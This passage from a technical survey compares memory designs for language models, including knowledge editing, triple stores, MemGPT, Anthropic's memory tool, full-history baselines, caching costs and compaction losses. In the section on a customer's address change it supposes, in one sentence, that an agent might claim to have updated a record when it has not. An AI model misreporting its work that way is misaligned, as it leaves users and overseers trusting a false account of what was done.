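| WISE | LLaMA-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| GRACE | LLaMA-2-7B | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

MemLLM performs about as well as WISE here. Its average is slightly higher, but that means little because the underlying models differ. Its performance barely drops when a question is reworded, as one would expect if both versions lead to the same query. Unlike the other two methods, it produces a list of edits that a person can read.

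Modarressi and colleagues also sorted the 216 failed edits into categories, whose counts add up to 203, leaving 13 failures unexplained. For an edit to succeed, the writer must extract a triple from the new statement, the reader must query it in a compatible way, and the answer must then follow the result.

A bigger problem with this comparison is that the usual tests of knowledge editing are far too easy. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) identified four ways these tests inflate scores. Two are fairly mild. The tests repeat the wording of the edit, and they give credit for partial matches. The other two leak the answer. Under "teacher forcing", the test inserts the correct tokens while the model is answering. If the new answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with "Pablo", the test replaces this with "Horacio" and gives credit if the model continues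 with "Coppola". The test also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, so anything the model would have added doesn't count.

Yang and colleagues then let the models answer freely after a single edit each. For Mistral-7B on ZsRE, the reliability of WISE fell from 0.948 to 0.033, and that of GRACE from 0.995 to 0.035. Models edited with either method often gave the right answer and then added false statements. Simpler editing methods scored higher on the same model and questions, between 0.44 and 0.72. But when the researchers made 1,000 edits in a row, average success fell to about 10%.

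These results do not include MemLLM, so how it would fare is unknown. It may have an advantage, because its read model learned to continue with normal text after a lookup. But the baselines it matched were much weaker than their published scores suggest.

### The missing comparison with stored text

The editing test has no RAG baseline, although most developers would try RAG first. A RAG system would save each new statement as a sentence and retrieve the one closest to each question.

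One argument for leaving it out is that triples take less space to store a large body of facts. A row in the triples table is three reference numbers. At four bytes each, 111 million rows take up about 1.3 gigabytes. The Wikipedia collection that Lewis and colleagues used for RAG had 21 million passages, and if each embedding consists of 768 four-byte numbers, a common size, the embeddings alone take up about 65 gigabytes. But MemLLM also needs an embedding for every distinct entity, which narrows the gap. Ten million entities would add 31 gigabytes. The passages also contain much that the triples leave out, such as reasons, conditions and quantities.

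The storage argument may hold for Wikipedia, but it is irrelevant to a test with 1,000 edits, which would take up a few megabytes as sentences with embeddings. A trivial method that solves the problem belongs in the comparison, so RAG should be included even though the stored sentence is practically the answer to the question. In later work by Ren and colleagues, a simple text store easily beat the best editing methods, which suggests that RAG would have been harder to beat than WISE.

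MemLLM has no full-history baseline either. At 20 tokens per statement, 1,000 edits come to 20,000 tokens, or 2% of a current one-million-token window. A developer could paste the entire list into the prompt and have the model find the relevant line.

Other limits come from MemLLM's design. Training covered 96 relation types, which suit encyclopedia articles. None of them can record that a user is allergic to peanuts or that a certain test fails on Tuesdays, so the current system would make a poor memory for an assistant. MemLLM also does not draw inferences across triples. If one triple gives a woman's mother and another gives the mother's mother, it cannot work out who the woman's grandmother is.

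Finally, the reader did not learn to treat an empty result as a sign that a fact is missing, or to respond that the answer is unknown. Instead, it continues the sentence with a name drawn from its weights.

### Later systems that only read

MemLLM's code is public, but there appears to be no published replication. Two later projects train models to query a store of triples in the middle of a sentence. Neither project cites MemLLM, and neither has a write command, so they have no memory unit by the definition used here. They are useful mainly as evidence about reading from such a store, and they include some comparisons that MemLLM lacks.

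Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, taught models to issue lookups during pretraining, an earlier stage than in MemLLM. They trained small models from scratch on about three billion tokens of Wikipedia text, in which a separate model had marked the facts and inserted lookups. These facts formed a database of 54.6 million triples. As in MemLLM, the loss excluded the returned values.

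One of the researchers' models, with 382 million weights, wrote short biographies in which 31.9% of the statements were correct. An otherwise identical model without lookups scored 14.0%, and LLaMA-2-7B, about 18 times as large, scored 34.0%. When the researchers disconnected the database, their model's score fell to 12.8%, so most of the knowledge was outside the weights. This makes knowledge easy to remove. In an experiment with invented authors, the researchers deleted the database entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test then could not distinguish the model's answers from those of a model that had never trained on that material, and the model's other abilities did not suffer.

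They also made a direct comparison with RAG, using a model with 355 million weights:

| System | Correct statements in biographies | Correct completions of factual sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Lookups in a database of triples | 23.9% | 58.7% |
| RAG with four Wikipedia articles | 20.1% | 75.8% |

RAG was slightly worse than the lookup model at biographies and much better at completing sentences. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it completed more sentences correctly because whole passages cover more facts. The comparison probably understates RAG's performance, because the scores listed for its underlying model without retrieval are those of OpenAI's original GPT-2, which did not have the same Wikipedia training as the lookup model. GPT-2 completed 28.4% of the sentences correctly, while the researchers' own standard model of the same size completed 44.9%.

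The other project uses an existing database. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights to query YAGO, a public collection of 109 million facts, about as many as MemLLM extracted from Wikipedia. Using a curated collection avoids the writing errors that badly hurt MemLLM's performance, but the model can't add new facts it comes across.

KARLA also changes how the model forms a query. Each of the 99 relations is a single new token in the model's vocabulary, so the model cannot query a relation that does not exist. When the model wrote relations as ordinary text instead, up to 11% of its queries named relations that were not in the database. A separate component handles names by finding ten candidate entities with vector search. A small language model picks the one that fits the context, which helps when two people share a name.

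To make training data, the researchers sampled facts from YAGO so that each relation appeared at least 1,000 times, then had GPT-5 mini write paragraphs around the facts with the queries in place. With 100 examples or fewer, the models hardly ever formed a correct query, and accuracy jumped at around 500. This may partly explain MemLLM's trouble with queries, since rare relations have far fewer examples in natural text, and so in Re-DocRED. Choosing the relation remained the hard part even with balanced data. On new paragraphs, the models named the right subject more than 99% of the time and the right relation 87% to 91% of the time.

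Crespin and colleagues also trained the model to handle missing facts. In 10% of the training queries, they replaced the result with a token that signals failure, and the model learned to continue the text using the knowledge stored in its weights. Because the failure is recorded, a program can mark which statements came from the database.

KARLA's main baseline was a form of RAG that places all of an entity's YAGO facts in the context window. On questions about obscure entities, the four-billion-parameter KARLA model was right 81% of the time and the baseline 56%. Much of this lead comes from short descriptions of each entity that KARLA inserts into the text. Without them, KARLA led by only 2 to 11 points, depending on model size. In longer texts, the two methods performed about equally. The paper claims that KARLA won there too, but in its reported scores the RAG baseline is slightly ahead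 at three of the four model sizes.

KARLA was tested on facts that contradict the model's weights. Each of 400 entities received all the facts of another entity of the same type, so that Paris might get London's population and area. The 1,072 test questions had to be answered from this altered database. KARLA gave the new answer 96.1% of the time and the RAG baseline 87.3%. For the best-known quarter of the entities, the gap widened to 95.6% against 77.8%, because the baseline often answered from its weights. MemLLM's counterfactual documents were meant to prevent this failure. However, the baseline was not trained to use facts in its context, so some of KARLA's advantage may come from training rather than from the query format.

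KARLA still cannot chain queries together. Its builders can add a new person quickly, but adding a new relation (a new kind of fact) requires further training.

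## Memory kept as text and files

A text file can store a new kind of fact without any changes, whereas KARLA needs further training first and ChatDB needs a new table or column. For example, a file can hold the note "her warehouse takes deliveries only before noon", although an encyclopedia's list of relations has no relation that fits it. Supporters of free-text memory, which has no fixed schema, agree with the 2023 argument that a model needs storage it can write to, but they don't think this storage needs its own format for facts. Some have since dropped special memory commands too.

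### MemGPT and the operating system analogy

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) bases its design on operating systems. An operating system lets programs use more main memory than the computer has by moving blocks of data between the small, fast main memory and a large, slow disk as needed. In MemGPT, the context window serves as main memory, and databases outside it serve as the disk.

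MemGPT divides the context window into three parts:

- The system instructions describe the memory and the functions for using it. The model cannot change them.
- The working context is a block of notes with a fixed size, for instance key facts about the user. The model can rewrite it, but only through function calls.
- The message queue holds the recent conversation. Its first entry is a summary of older messages that no longer fit.

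The model also has two stores outside the context window. A program automatically saves every message in recall storage, while archival storage holds texts of any length that the model has chosen to save.

With GPT-4, which at the time had a window of 8,192 tokens, the process works roughly like this:

1. When the window is 70% full, at about 5,700 tokens, the program inserts a warning. The model can respond by copying important information from the queue to the working context or archival storage.
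2. When the window is completely full, the program removes about half a window's worth of messages. It has the model write a new summary based on the old one and the removed messages.
3. The removed messages remain in recall storage. The model can search for them there, and the results arrive a page at a time so that they don't overflow the window.

The model can also add a flag to a function call that makes the model run again as soon as the function returns. It can then search, read the results and search again before replying to the user.

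Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT with questions about five earlier chat sessions. MemGPT raised GPT-4's accuracy from 32.1% to 92.5%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo improved less, from 38.7% to 66.9%, which suggests that the design depends on how well the model handles function calls.

These results are weaker evidence for memory writes than they look. A program had already saved the full conversations, so the model only had to search them, while the baseline got a lossy summary. Each session had about a dozen messages. At the 50 tokens per message that Packer and colleagues assume elsewhere, all five sessions come to about 3,000 tokens, which would have fit in GPT-4's context window. A baseline given the full history was therefore possible and would have been much harder to beat.

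### Anthropic's memory tool

Anthropic released a simpler design in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the memory is a directory named /memories, and its Claude models manage it with six commands:

| Command | Effect | When the command fails |
|---|---|---|
| view | Lists a directory two levels deep, or shows a file with line numbers | The path does not exist |
| create | Makes a new file containing the given text | The file already exists |
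| str_replace | Replaces one passage of a file, or deletes it | The passage is missing or occurs more than once |
| insert | Adds text after a given line | The file has no such line |
| delete | Removes a file, or a directory and everything in it | The path does not exist |
| rename | Renames or moves a file or directory | The new name is already in use |

The controller is the developer's application, which runs each command on storage the developer chooses. The "files" may be rows in a database, as long as the application presents them as files. The application must reject any path that leads outside /memories, or a command could reach other files on the machine.

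In Anthropic's example, a user asks for help with a customer service ticket. Claude views the directory and finds a file of customer service guidelines and another of refund policies. It opens the guidelines, which include a rule to address customers by their first name. It then offers to help write a response based on these guidelines and asks for the ticket's details.

The tool has no search command, so Claude has to look through file names and open the files that seem relevant. It also has to read long files in parts, because each view cuts off after 16,000 characters. Clear file names and short files therefore make stored information much easier to retrieve.

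A model might not check its memory unprompted, so when a developer turns on the tool, Anthropic's software adds an instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. It begins, "ALWAYS VIEW YOUR MEMORY DIRECTORY BEFORE DOING ANYTHING ELSE". It also tells Claude to record its progress while it works, and to assume that its context window could be reset at any moment, losing whatever is not in a file. As a result, even a trivial request begins with an extra round trip to the memory.

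For software projects that take many sessions, Anthropic recommends planning the files in advance. In the first session, Claude creates a progress log, a checklist of features and a note on how to start the program. In each later session, it reads these first and updates the log before the session ends. Claude should mark a feature as complete only after testing it end to end, since it will rely on that mark in later sessions.

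The developer can combine the tool with compaction, so that the files preserve details that the summary might lose.

### Why an edit needs exactly one match

The str_replace command replaces old text with new text, and works only if the old text occurs in the file exactly once, character for character. Anthropic had used the same rule in a coding agent for an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company tried several ways for a model to specify an edit and found this one the most reliable.

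The rule catches two kinds of mistake. If the old text isn't in the file, either the model has reproduced it incorrectly or another session has changed it. If the old text occurs twice, the edit is ambiguous, so the program returns the line numbers of both occurrences, and the model can try again with more of the surrounding text.

Edits by line number have no such protection. If another session adds a line at the top of a file after Claude has viewed it, a command to insert text after line 12 will put the text one line too early, with no error.

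The create command is less safe. The description Claude receives mentions overwriting files, but Anthropic recommends returning an error if the file already exists. Developers may choose either behavior, and if they choose overwriting, a model that doesn't check the directory first can erase an old file by reusing its name.

### The 39% gain

When Anthropic launched its memory tool, *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reported a 39% improvement in performance in an internal test of agents on complex search tasks. That figure, which now appears in other accounts of agent memory, is for the memory tool combined with context editing, a feature that automatically clears old tool results from the context window. Context editing alone gave a 29% improvement.

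Most of the gain therefore came from clearing out old text. If both figures are relative to the same baseline, adding the memory tool raised performance from 1.29 to 1.39 times that baseline, an improvement of about 8%. Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks, the baseline score or a result for the memory tool alone. Anthropic also reported an 84% reduction in tokens in a separate test, a 100-turn web search, and credited it to context editing.

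The 39% is easy to misread. A news site's explainer, also called *Agent Memory*, gives both percentages correctly in its text but attributes the whole 39% to agent memory in a picture caption.

### Memory as an ordinary folder

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* announced memory for Managed Agents, a service in which an agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The memory is part of the sandbox's filesystem. The agent can work on the files with bash, a standard command line, and by running code, so it needs no memory commands. Anthropic's reason is that agents use memory best "when it builds on the tools they already use".

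Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes memory stores, which are collections of text documents. The developer can attach up to eight stores to a session. Each one appears as a folder under /mnt/memory/, and the system prompt includes a short description of it. If the developer makes a store read-only, the filesystem rejects writes to it. A company could share one read-only store of standards among all its agents and give each customer a separate store that agents can change. Each store can hold 10,000 documents, and the service keeps earlier versions of them.

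Ordinary tools make up for the missing search command by letting the model look for "Bergen" in every file at once. They also make larger accidents possible, because a careless search-and-replace script can alter thousands of files in a second, whereas each str_replace command changes one passage.

The principle is much older than language models. Piskala (2026), in *From "Everything is a File" to "Files Are All You Need"*, traces it to Unix, an operating system from the early 1970s. Unix let programmers treat disks, terminals and other devices as files instead of using separate commands for each. Piskala sees the same benefit for agents, which otherwise need a different interface for every service. But he notes that simple text search is not enough for very large collections, and that some information doesn't fit well into plain text.

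Anthropic's announcement doesn't report a test comparing mounted folders with the six commands. Among the customers it quotes, the Japanese company Rakuten reports 97% fewer first-pass errors, and the document company Wisedocs reports 30% faster verification. These figures are not much help without details of what the companies compared.

Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, provides better evidence that familiar tools matter. He investigated why some Claude models had trouble with the edit command in Pi, a coding agent. The command takes a list of edits, each with an old text and a new text. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 often added invented fields, such as "requireUnique", so Pi rejected the commands. The old and new texts were correct in the calls that Ronacher inspected. When he continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Older Claude models didn't have the problem.

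Ronacher thinks Anthropic trains its newer models with Claude Code, its own coding agent, or with something similar. Claude Code's edit command has a simpler format, and its software silently ignores unknown fields, so the models never learn to avoid them. He calls this a hypothesis because Anthropic does not publish its training setup. If it's right, a custom memory language could become harder for models to use as they get better at their usual tools. However, the errors vanished in Ronacher's tests once he turned on strict mode, which apparently prevents the model from generating fields that the tool's description doesn't allow.

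*Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), from Letta, a company run by the MemGPT team, makes the same argument for familiar tools. The argument is based on a test with conversations stored in a file.

### How OpenAI and Google handle memory writes

OpenAI and Google also let agents write to memory directly, but both leave much of the writing to a separate step.

OpenAI gave ChatGPT its first memory feature in April 2024. Users can ask ChatGPT to remember something for future chats, and OpenAI calls the results saved memories. For developers who build their own agents, OpenAI offers a system of files. Its guide to the system, also titled *Agent Memory*, describes a short summary that a program adds to the agent's instructions at the start of each run. If the task resembles earlier work, the agent searches a longer file, MEMORY.md, and opens notes on individual conversations only if it needs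 more detail.

The agent can edit MEMORY.md during a run if it finds an outdated entry or the user asks for a change, but most of the writing happens in two phases after the session closes. First, a model reads the conversation and writes a summary and compact notes. A second model then merges the notes from many conversations into MEMORY.md and the short summary. If a conversation is too long for the first model, the program cuts out the middle, so anything mentioned only there is lost.

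Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* stores memories as short statements, each linked to a particular user. A developer can choose between two kinds of write:

- GenerateMemories has a model extract the important facts from a conversation and combine them with what is already in the store. It can run in the background.
- CreateMemory lets the agent itself decide when to save something and what it should contain.

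To read from memory, the application fetches either everything stored about a user or the statements most similar to the current conversation, and adds them to the prompt.

Background writing lets the agent concentrate on its task. But the extraction model works only from a transcript and has to predict which details will matter later. Any fact it leaves out is missing from the store, whereas an agent that edits a file can choose its own wording and check the result.

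### One change in four interfaces

Suppose that a company's assistant learns that a customer, Ingrid Dahl, has moved from Oslo to Bergen. The same change looks very different depending on the interface:

| Interface | The change |
|---|---|
| Triple command | MEM_WRITE{Ingrid Dahl >> lives in >> Bergen} |
| SQL | UPDATE customers SET city = 'Bergen' WHERE id = 4127; |
| File edit | {"command": "str_replace", "path": "/memories/dahl.md", "old_str": "Lives in Oslo", "new_str": "Lives in Bergen"} |
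| Plain language | "Ingrid Dahl has moved from Oslo to Bergen. Please update her record." |

The triple command adds a row to the table, but RET-LLM and MemLLM have no command for deleting the old one. Unless the controller has its own rule for removing the old row, a later query will return both cities. If the company has two customers named Ingrid Dahl, the table will treat them as one person.

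The SQL command replaces the old city and identifies the customer by number, so it avoids both problems. But if the model writes the condition as WHERE city = 'Oslo', the command changes the city to Bergen for every customer in Oslo. The database will run it without an error, but it reports how many rows changed, so a program could stop when the number is not 1. Even with the right condition, the command changes only the city. If postal codes are in a separate column, the customer's old code remains there, and there may be no record that she ever lived in Oslo.

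For the file edit, imagine that her file contains two lines:

- Lives in Oslo.
- Deliver to the Oslo office, weekdays only.

If the model had given just "Oslo" as the old text, the edit would have failed because the word appears twice. "Lives in Oslo" appears once, so the edit succeeds. The second line stays unchanged, which could be correct if she still works at the Oslo office. Other files might also mention her, such as a list of customers to invite to an event in Oslo. Requiring an exact match ensures that the edit changes the intended passage, but not that the rest of the memory is consistent with the change.

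A plain-language request can cover all of this. The model can search every file, keep the old address as history and ask about the office. It can also pick the wrong Ingrid Dahl, change the delivery address without asking, or say that it has updated the record when it hasn't. The same request may produce different results if it is sent twice.

### Too loose or too rigid

A request in plain language must eventually become an exact operation, and Piskala advises letting the model translate it into code. He argues that "find the relevant customer records" is ambiguous in a way that an SQL query is not, and that people can test code or run it in a sandbox before they rely on it.

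*Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for agents that work on long projects. People like to manage memory in conversation, for instance by asking an agent to save a document, but Memorix works through a command line that needs exact file paths and version numbers. The team concluded that natural language is "too loose for exact memory operations" and the command line alone "too rigid for ordinary use".

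When someone edits a file in Memorix, the system saves a new version and leaves the old one unchanged. A selection of files at particular versions gets its own permanent identifier and can appear in a project as an ordinary folder. If an agent makes a mistake, a developer can use the identifier to look up exactly what the agent had read. A request for "the current C++ rules" would not allow this, because it may refer to a different text next week.

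Memorix deals with the problem in two ways. It comes with a command-line manual that the agent opens only when needed, so the user can ask for something in plain language and the agent can work out the command. It also stores a short description of what each selection is for. The agent can search these descriptions for a suitable selection and then use its identifier.

This seems a sensible division of work, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it. Their evaluation covers task success, cost, speed, versions and storage, but does not compare interfaces. The agent could still translate a request into the wrong command.

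Some of their other experiments do show how unreliable written instructions can be. They delivered the same project rules to coding agents in eight ways, and no agent in any run followed the rule that was supposed to take priority over the others. Claude Code followed a rule about JavaScript files in all four runs when the rules were in CLAUDE.md, but never when they were in AGENTS.md, because it doesn't load files with that name.

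They also measured the effect of outdated text, using programming tasks that depend on the version of a software library:

| Documentation given to the agent | Matplotlib tasks passed | Torch tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct version | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| None | 58.7% | 71.1% |
| Wrong versions | 52.7% | 37.8% |

So an agent with the wrong documentation did worse than one with no documentation at all, by a huge margin for Torch.

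On a benchmark of 99 related coding tasks, agents with Memorix solved 64 (64.6%), agents with the best rival memory system solved 59 (59.6%), and agents without memory solved 44 (44.4%). The improvement over no memory is convincing, but the lead over the best rival is only five tasks.

### Does organizing the files help?

Anthropic's documentation tells Claude to keep its memory directory organized. This instruction assumes that models can do so and that it is worth the effort. *Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* (July 2026) tested both assumptions. One agent filed incoming information, another answered questions from the files and cited its sources, and a third carried out tasks, and the system turned the records of those tasks into reusable instructions. The material came from long conversations and tasks in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated environment.

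The researchers compared three forms of memory: folders organized by an agent, the original text left unorganized, and a system that retrieves chunks of text. They also varied the amount of material, the strength of the models, and the tools, which ranged from a full command line to functions like those of Anthropic's memory tool.

When there was a lot of material, organizing it into folders roughly halved the effort of finding information, but the organization itself did not make any agent in the study more accurate. No form of memory gave the best answers in every setting.

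*Librarian Agents* (October 2026) describes a test of 435 questions about 49 collections of files that agents had organized. The researchers repeated the test after rearranging the files in two ways, without changing their contents. In one version they removed the folder structure, and in the other they moved files into the wrong folders.

| Arrangement | Correct answers | Tokens used to find information |
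|---|---|---|
| Original folders | 55.9% | 3,635 |
| No folder structure | 57.7% | 5,497 |
| Files in the wrong folders | 51.7% | 3,612 |

Without folders, the agent used about 50% more tokens and did just as well. Folders show an agent where to look but add no information, so a persistent agent can find the same passage without them. With misleading folders, the agent searched no longer than before and answered wrongly more often, probably because it gave up after looking in the wrong place. That increase in wrong answers was only about four points, with standard errors of nearly three points on each score, so it could be partly chance.

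Keeping a memory organized was also difficult. In the July study, the organization broke down as the memory grew, except with the strongest filing agent. The choice of tools changed the resulting folders as much as the choice of model did. A model that keeps tidy files with one set of tools may keep messy ones with another, so comparisons between models may not hold when the tools change.

A November 2026 paper, *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In its system, SOMEM, agents arrange past conversations into documents by topic while keeping the original evidence. SOMEM performed well on three memory benchmarks, in some settings with fewer tokens, but the topic documents may not be the only reason, since the system also keeps the original evidence. The benchmarks mostly involve questions about past conversations, and other language models graded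 the answers. SOMEM checks that the references in its documents lead to real evidence, but it can't check that the documents describe that evidence correctly.

Accumulated memory still helped every model measured in the July study, and early entries kept their value. A strong agent did best with a verbatim log of earlier attempts, while a weak agent did badly with the log and needed instructions that a strong model had distilled from it.

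## Keeping the full record instead of writing a memory

Some researchers take the idea of a verbatim log further and argue that a model shouldn't select facts to write down. An ordinary program can save everything that happens, and the model can read or search the whole record when it has a question to answer.

### Extraction is a guess about future questions

Most memory systems rely on fact extraction, in which a model turns a conversation into short statements and discards the rest. A prompt in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) limits the model to six facts from each 256 tokens of conversation. The model should leave out generic commentary, duplicate details and, if there are many candidates, "low-value micro-actions". It might well discard a remark that the spare key is under the blue flowerpot as one of those, and the system then couldn't answer if the user later asked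 where the key was.

*Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026) describes extraction as "a bet on future relevance". It adds that paraphrasing can hurt search, because users tend to repeat their own words, which match the original text better than a model's restatement. The claim about search is less certain, because *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) found extracted facts easier to search than dialogue, since one fact can gather what the speakers spread over several turns. But the facts had also lost 14.5% more of the correct answers' content than the dialogue had.

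If the full record is kept, a model that fails to find a fact can search again with other words, whereas a fact left out of a written memory is lost once the original text is gone. A better model can also reread the text later, and 100,000 tokens of conversation take up less than half a megabyte. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a test of agents that answer questions about building projects, found that missing facts often limited performance. The agents usually received notes on the right project and topic, but the notes often lacked key facts.

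In tests by Zhou and colleagues, extraction worked best when the system rewrote little and stored both sides of the conversation. Taking this approach to its limit would mean keeping the full record.

### Mem0 against the full history

*Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared Mem0, an open-source memory framework, with a baseline that gave the answering model the full, raw conversation. Mem0 has a model extract facts from short segments of a conversation, then stores an embedding of each fact. For each question, it fetches the 20 closest facts, and another model answers from them.

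They used three benchmarks:

- LoCoMo has ten AI-generated conversations between fictional people, about 16,000 tokens each on average, and 1,986 questions. Some ask for a single fact, and others require the model to combine facts or work out dates.
- LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history of about 102,000 tokens. Some depend on several sessions or on a fact that later changed, and some have no answer in the history.
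- PersonaMem v2 has 589 questions that test whether a model's answers fit a user's habits, preferences and background. The histories average 23,000 tokens.

| Benchmark | Mem0, answers by GPT-5-mini | Full history in GPT-5-mini | Full history in GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 57.68% | 92.85% | 81.69% |
| LongMemEval | 49.00% | 82.40% | 48.20% |
| PersonaMem v2 | 62.48% | 69.75% | 60.50% |

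GPT-5-mini scored higher with the full history than with a written memory on all three benchmarks, and by more than 33 points on two of them. The gap was smallest for habits and preferences, which are stable facts that extraction handles well. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did much worse with the same histories, so keeping everything only helps a model that can use that much text.

The paper gives three examples of information Mem0 lost. When asked how many days had passed between visits to two museums, it answered 0 instead of 7 because it had stored an interest in "art-themed day trips" but no dates. It gave a user's previous occupation as managing interns at a startup, when the user had been a marketing specialist there. It also reported two yoga classes a week after the user had increased to three.

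Part of the gap may come from the setup. GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, extracted the facts with little reasoning. Mem0 stored about 206 facts per history, but the answering model received only 20 of them. The whole store was about 3,000 tokens, so the researchers could have put all of it in the prompt. Without that test, it's unclear how often Mem0 had stored the right fact but failed to retrieve it.

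Better extraction helps. When *Retrieval Beats Cheap Structured Memory* (2026) switched from an extraction model with 8 billion weights to one with 70 billion, the score of its fact store rose by 29.2 points. But using the larger model cost 1.8 times as much as giving the answering model the full history.

Newer comparisons show a smaller gap. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) tested each kind of memory with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On LongMemEval, the model scored 66.6% with the full history, 65.6% with the paper's own system, StateMem, and 59.4% with Mem0. These are single runs, so the one-point lead over StateMem means little. *Memory Beyond Recall* (2026) also found the full history strongest with this model on both LongMemEval and PersonaMem v2, although the paper's own memory system closed most of the gap on PersonaMem v2.

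### When a memory becomes cheaper

Reading 100,000 tokens for every question sounds wasteful, but prompt caching makes it much cheaper. The provider saves its processing of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt starts with the same text. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit assumed a 90% discount on repeated input, which gives these costs for N questions about one history:

Full history: F + (N − 1) · c

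Memory: W + N · r

For a LongMemEval history of 101,601 tokens, the first full reading costs F = $0.0265, and each later question costs c = $0.0036. Writing the memory costs W = $0.0437, and each question answered from it costs r = $0.0013. The two totals are equal when

N = (W − F + c) / (c − r) = 0.0208 / 0.0023 ≈ 9

The memory is therefore cheaper from the tenth question on. After 20 questions it has cost 7.0 cents, 26% less than the 9.5 cents for the full history. The memory breaks even at 13 questions for a history of 30,000 tokens and at nine for one of 500,000.

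Writing the memory costs more than reading the full histories once, even though GPT-5-nano, which writes it, is the cheaper model. The extraction prompts for the 500 histories contained about 2.4 times as many tokens as the histories themselves, and the model generated 41.6 million output tokens.

The calculation also counts right and wrong answers equally. If we account for each system's accuracy on LongMemEval, the full history stays cheaper per correct answer until roughly the 37th question.

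Caching terms matter even more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists $10 per million input tokens and $1 per million cached ones, the 90% discount the researchers assumed. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the input price and cut the cached price to $0.25. At that 97.5% discount, c in the example would fall to about $0.0017, and the break-even point would rise from ten questions to around 50.

Anthropic's caches, however, expire after five minutes or an hour, so someone who asks one question a day pays to have the full history read again each time. In that case, a memory is cheaper from the second question on. Cost therefore favors the full history for a long working session and a memory for an assistant that people consult occasionally.

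### What a window holds and what compaction loses

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested how many facts a model can use in its context window. They generated sentences about invented drugs, each stating how strongly one compound binds to one target. They put up to 10,000 of these sentences in Claude Sonnet 4.5's 200,000-token context window and asked for individual values.

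The model recalled nearly everything that fit in its context window. It scored 100% with 7,000 facts, which nearly filled the window, and averaged at least 99% with every smaller number tested. It also had no trouble with 1,000 facts chosen to be easily confused. With 8,000 facts, the input exceeded the window and the request failed.

That limit has already risen. At 27 tokens per fact, a window of one million tokens holds about 37,000 facts. This experiment doesn't show whether recall would stay perfect over that length.

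A system that reaches the limit often resorts to compaction. Zahn and Chana had the model compress 2,000 facts (111,000 characters) into a summary of about 3,000 characters, then asked it about 20 of the facts. It answered 40% correctly. For the other 60%, it reported that it no longer had the information rather than making up a value.

The true loss was probably greater than 60%. The facts averaged about 55 characters, so the summary had room for around 54 of them in full, and it seems unlikely that it could preserve 800. In another of the paper's experiments, the same model recalled nothing after the text had shrunk to a fifth of its length. The 20 questions may have happened to be about facts that the summary kept.

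The second compaction test used instructions instead of facts. The researchers scattered 20 project constraints through a conversation of 88 turns. One was that the client had vetoed the database Redis, and another that the program should retry a failed request seven times instead of the usual three. They then summarized the conversation, added more work, summarized again, and so on:

| Rounds of compaction | Constraints preserved |
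|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 46% |

This kind of loss is more dangerous than a missing number. A model asked for a binding strength can detect that the value is missing. But nobody asks about the Redis veto, so the model falls back on the usual choice, which may well be Redis.

The original conversation was only about 23,000 characters, so no current system would need to compress it, but the same thing could happen in a much longer project. That is a good reason not to let a summary replace the record, though a system can use summaries and still keep the full text, as MemGPT does.

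### How exact keys help

Zahn and Chana's alternative is a store of "Knowledge Objects". Each one contains a subject, a predicate (the property or relation), a value and a note on where the fact came from. It is a triple with its source attached. The store finds each object by a key computed from the subject and predicate:

key = hash(subject, predicate)

A hash function turns any text into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. A small model picks out the subject and predicate from the question. A program hashes them to get a key and fetches the object stored under it, and a larger model writes the answer. The lookup takes about as long with a million facts as with a hundred.

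This store scored 100% at every size, including 10,000 facts, but the test strongly favored it. Each pair of subject and predicate had exactly one value, and each question named the subject and predicate. A generator produced the facts in structured form, so the scaling test didn't involve extracting them from conversation. The result mainly confirms that a database can retrieve stored values when given clean keys.

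When the researchers reworded the predicates, accuracy fell to 80%. A question might use the phrase "Ki value of Erlotinib against EGFR" when the store had the fact under "Ki for EGFR inhibition". The two phrases have different hashes, so the lookup finds nothing. A table of synonyms would help, and so would the similarity search that RET-LLM used as a fallback.

Ordinary RAG also scored 100% at every size. To show an advantage for exact keys, the researchers tested groups of nearly identical documents, such as reports on the same drug from trials in different years. Vector search ranked the right document first only 20% of the time, while a search that also matched keys always did. However, each group had only four documents, so a RAG system that fetches five could give the model the whole group and let it pick the right year. The plain key also can't distinguish these reports unless the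 predicate includes the trial, because they all share the subject "Erlotinib".

The paper reports that its store costs $0.002 per question, compared with $0.57 for a full context window, a 252-fold difference. The $0.57 figure appears to assume that every token is billed at full price for each question. With a 90% caching discount, the full window would cost closer to 25 times as much as the store.

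### Searching the record

A system can keep the full record and put only relevant passages in the context window. The simplest way to find them is keyword search. BM25, a standard formula for it, ranks passages by how many of the query's words they contain and gives rare words more weight. In *Retrieval Beats Cheap Structured Memory*, a BM25 search of the raw conversations scored 39.4% on 160 LoCoMo questions, compared with 30.6% for putting the full history in the window. The difference could be chance, but the search cost less than 5% as much. On LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed, the search scored 73.6%, compared with 37.5% for the fact store with the small extraction model.

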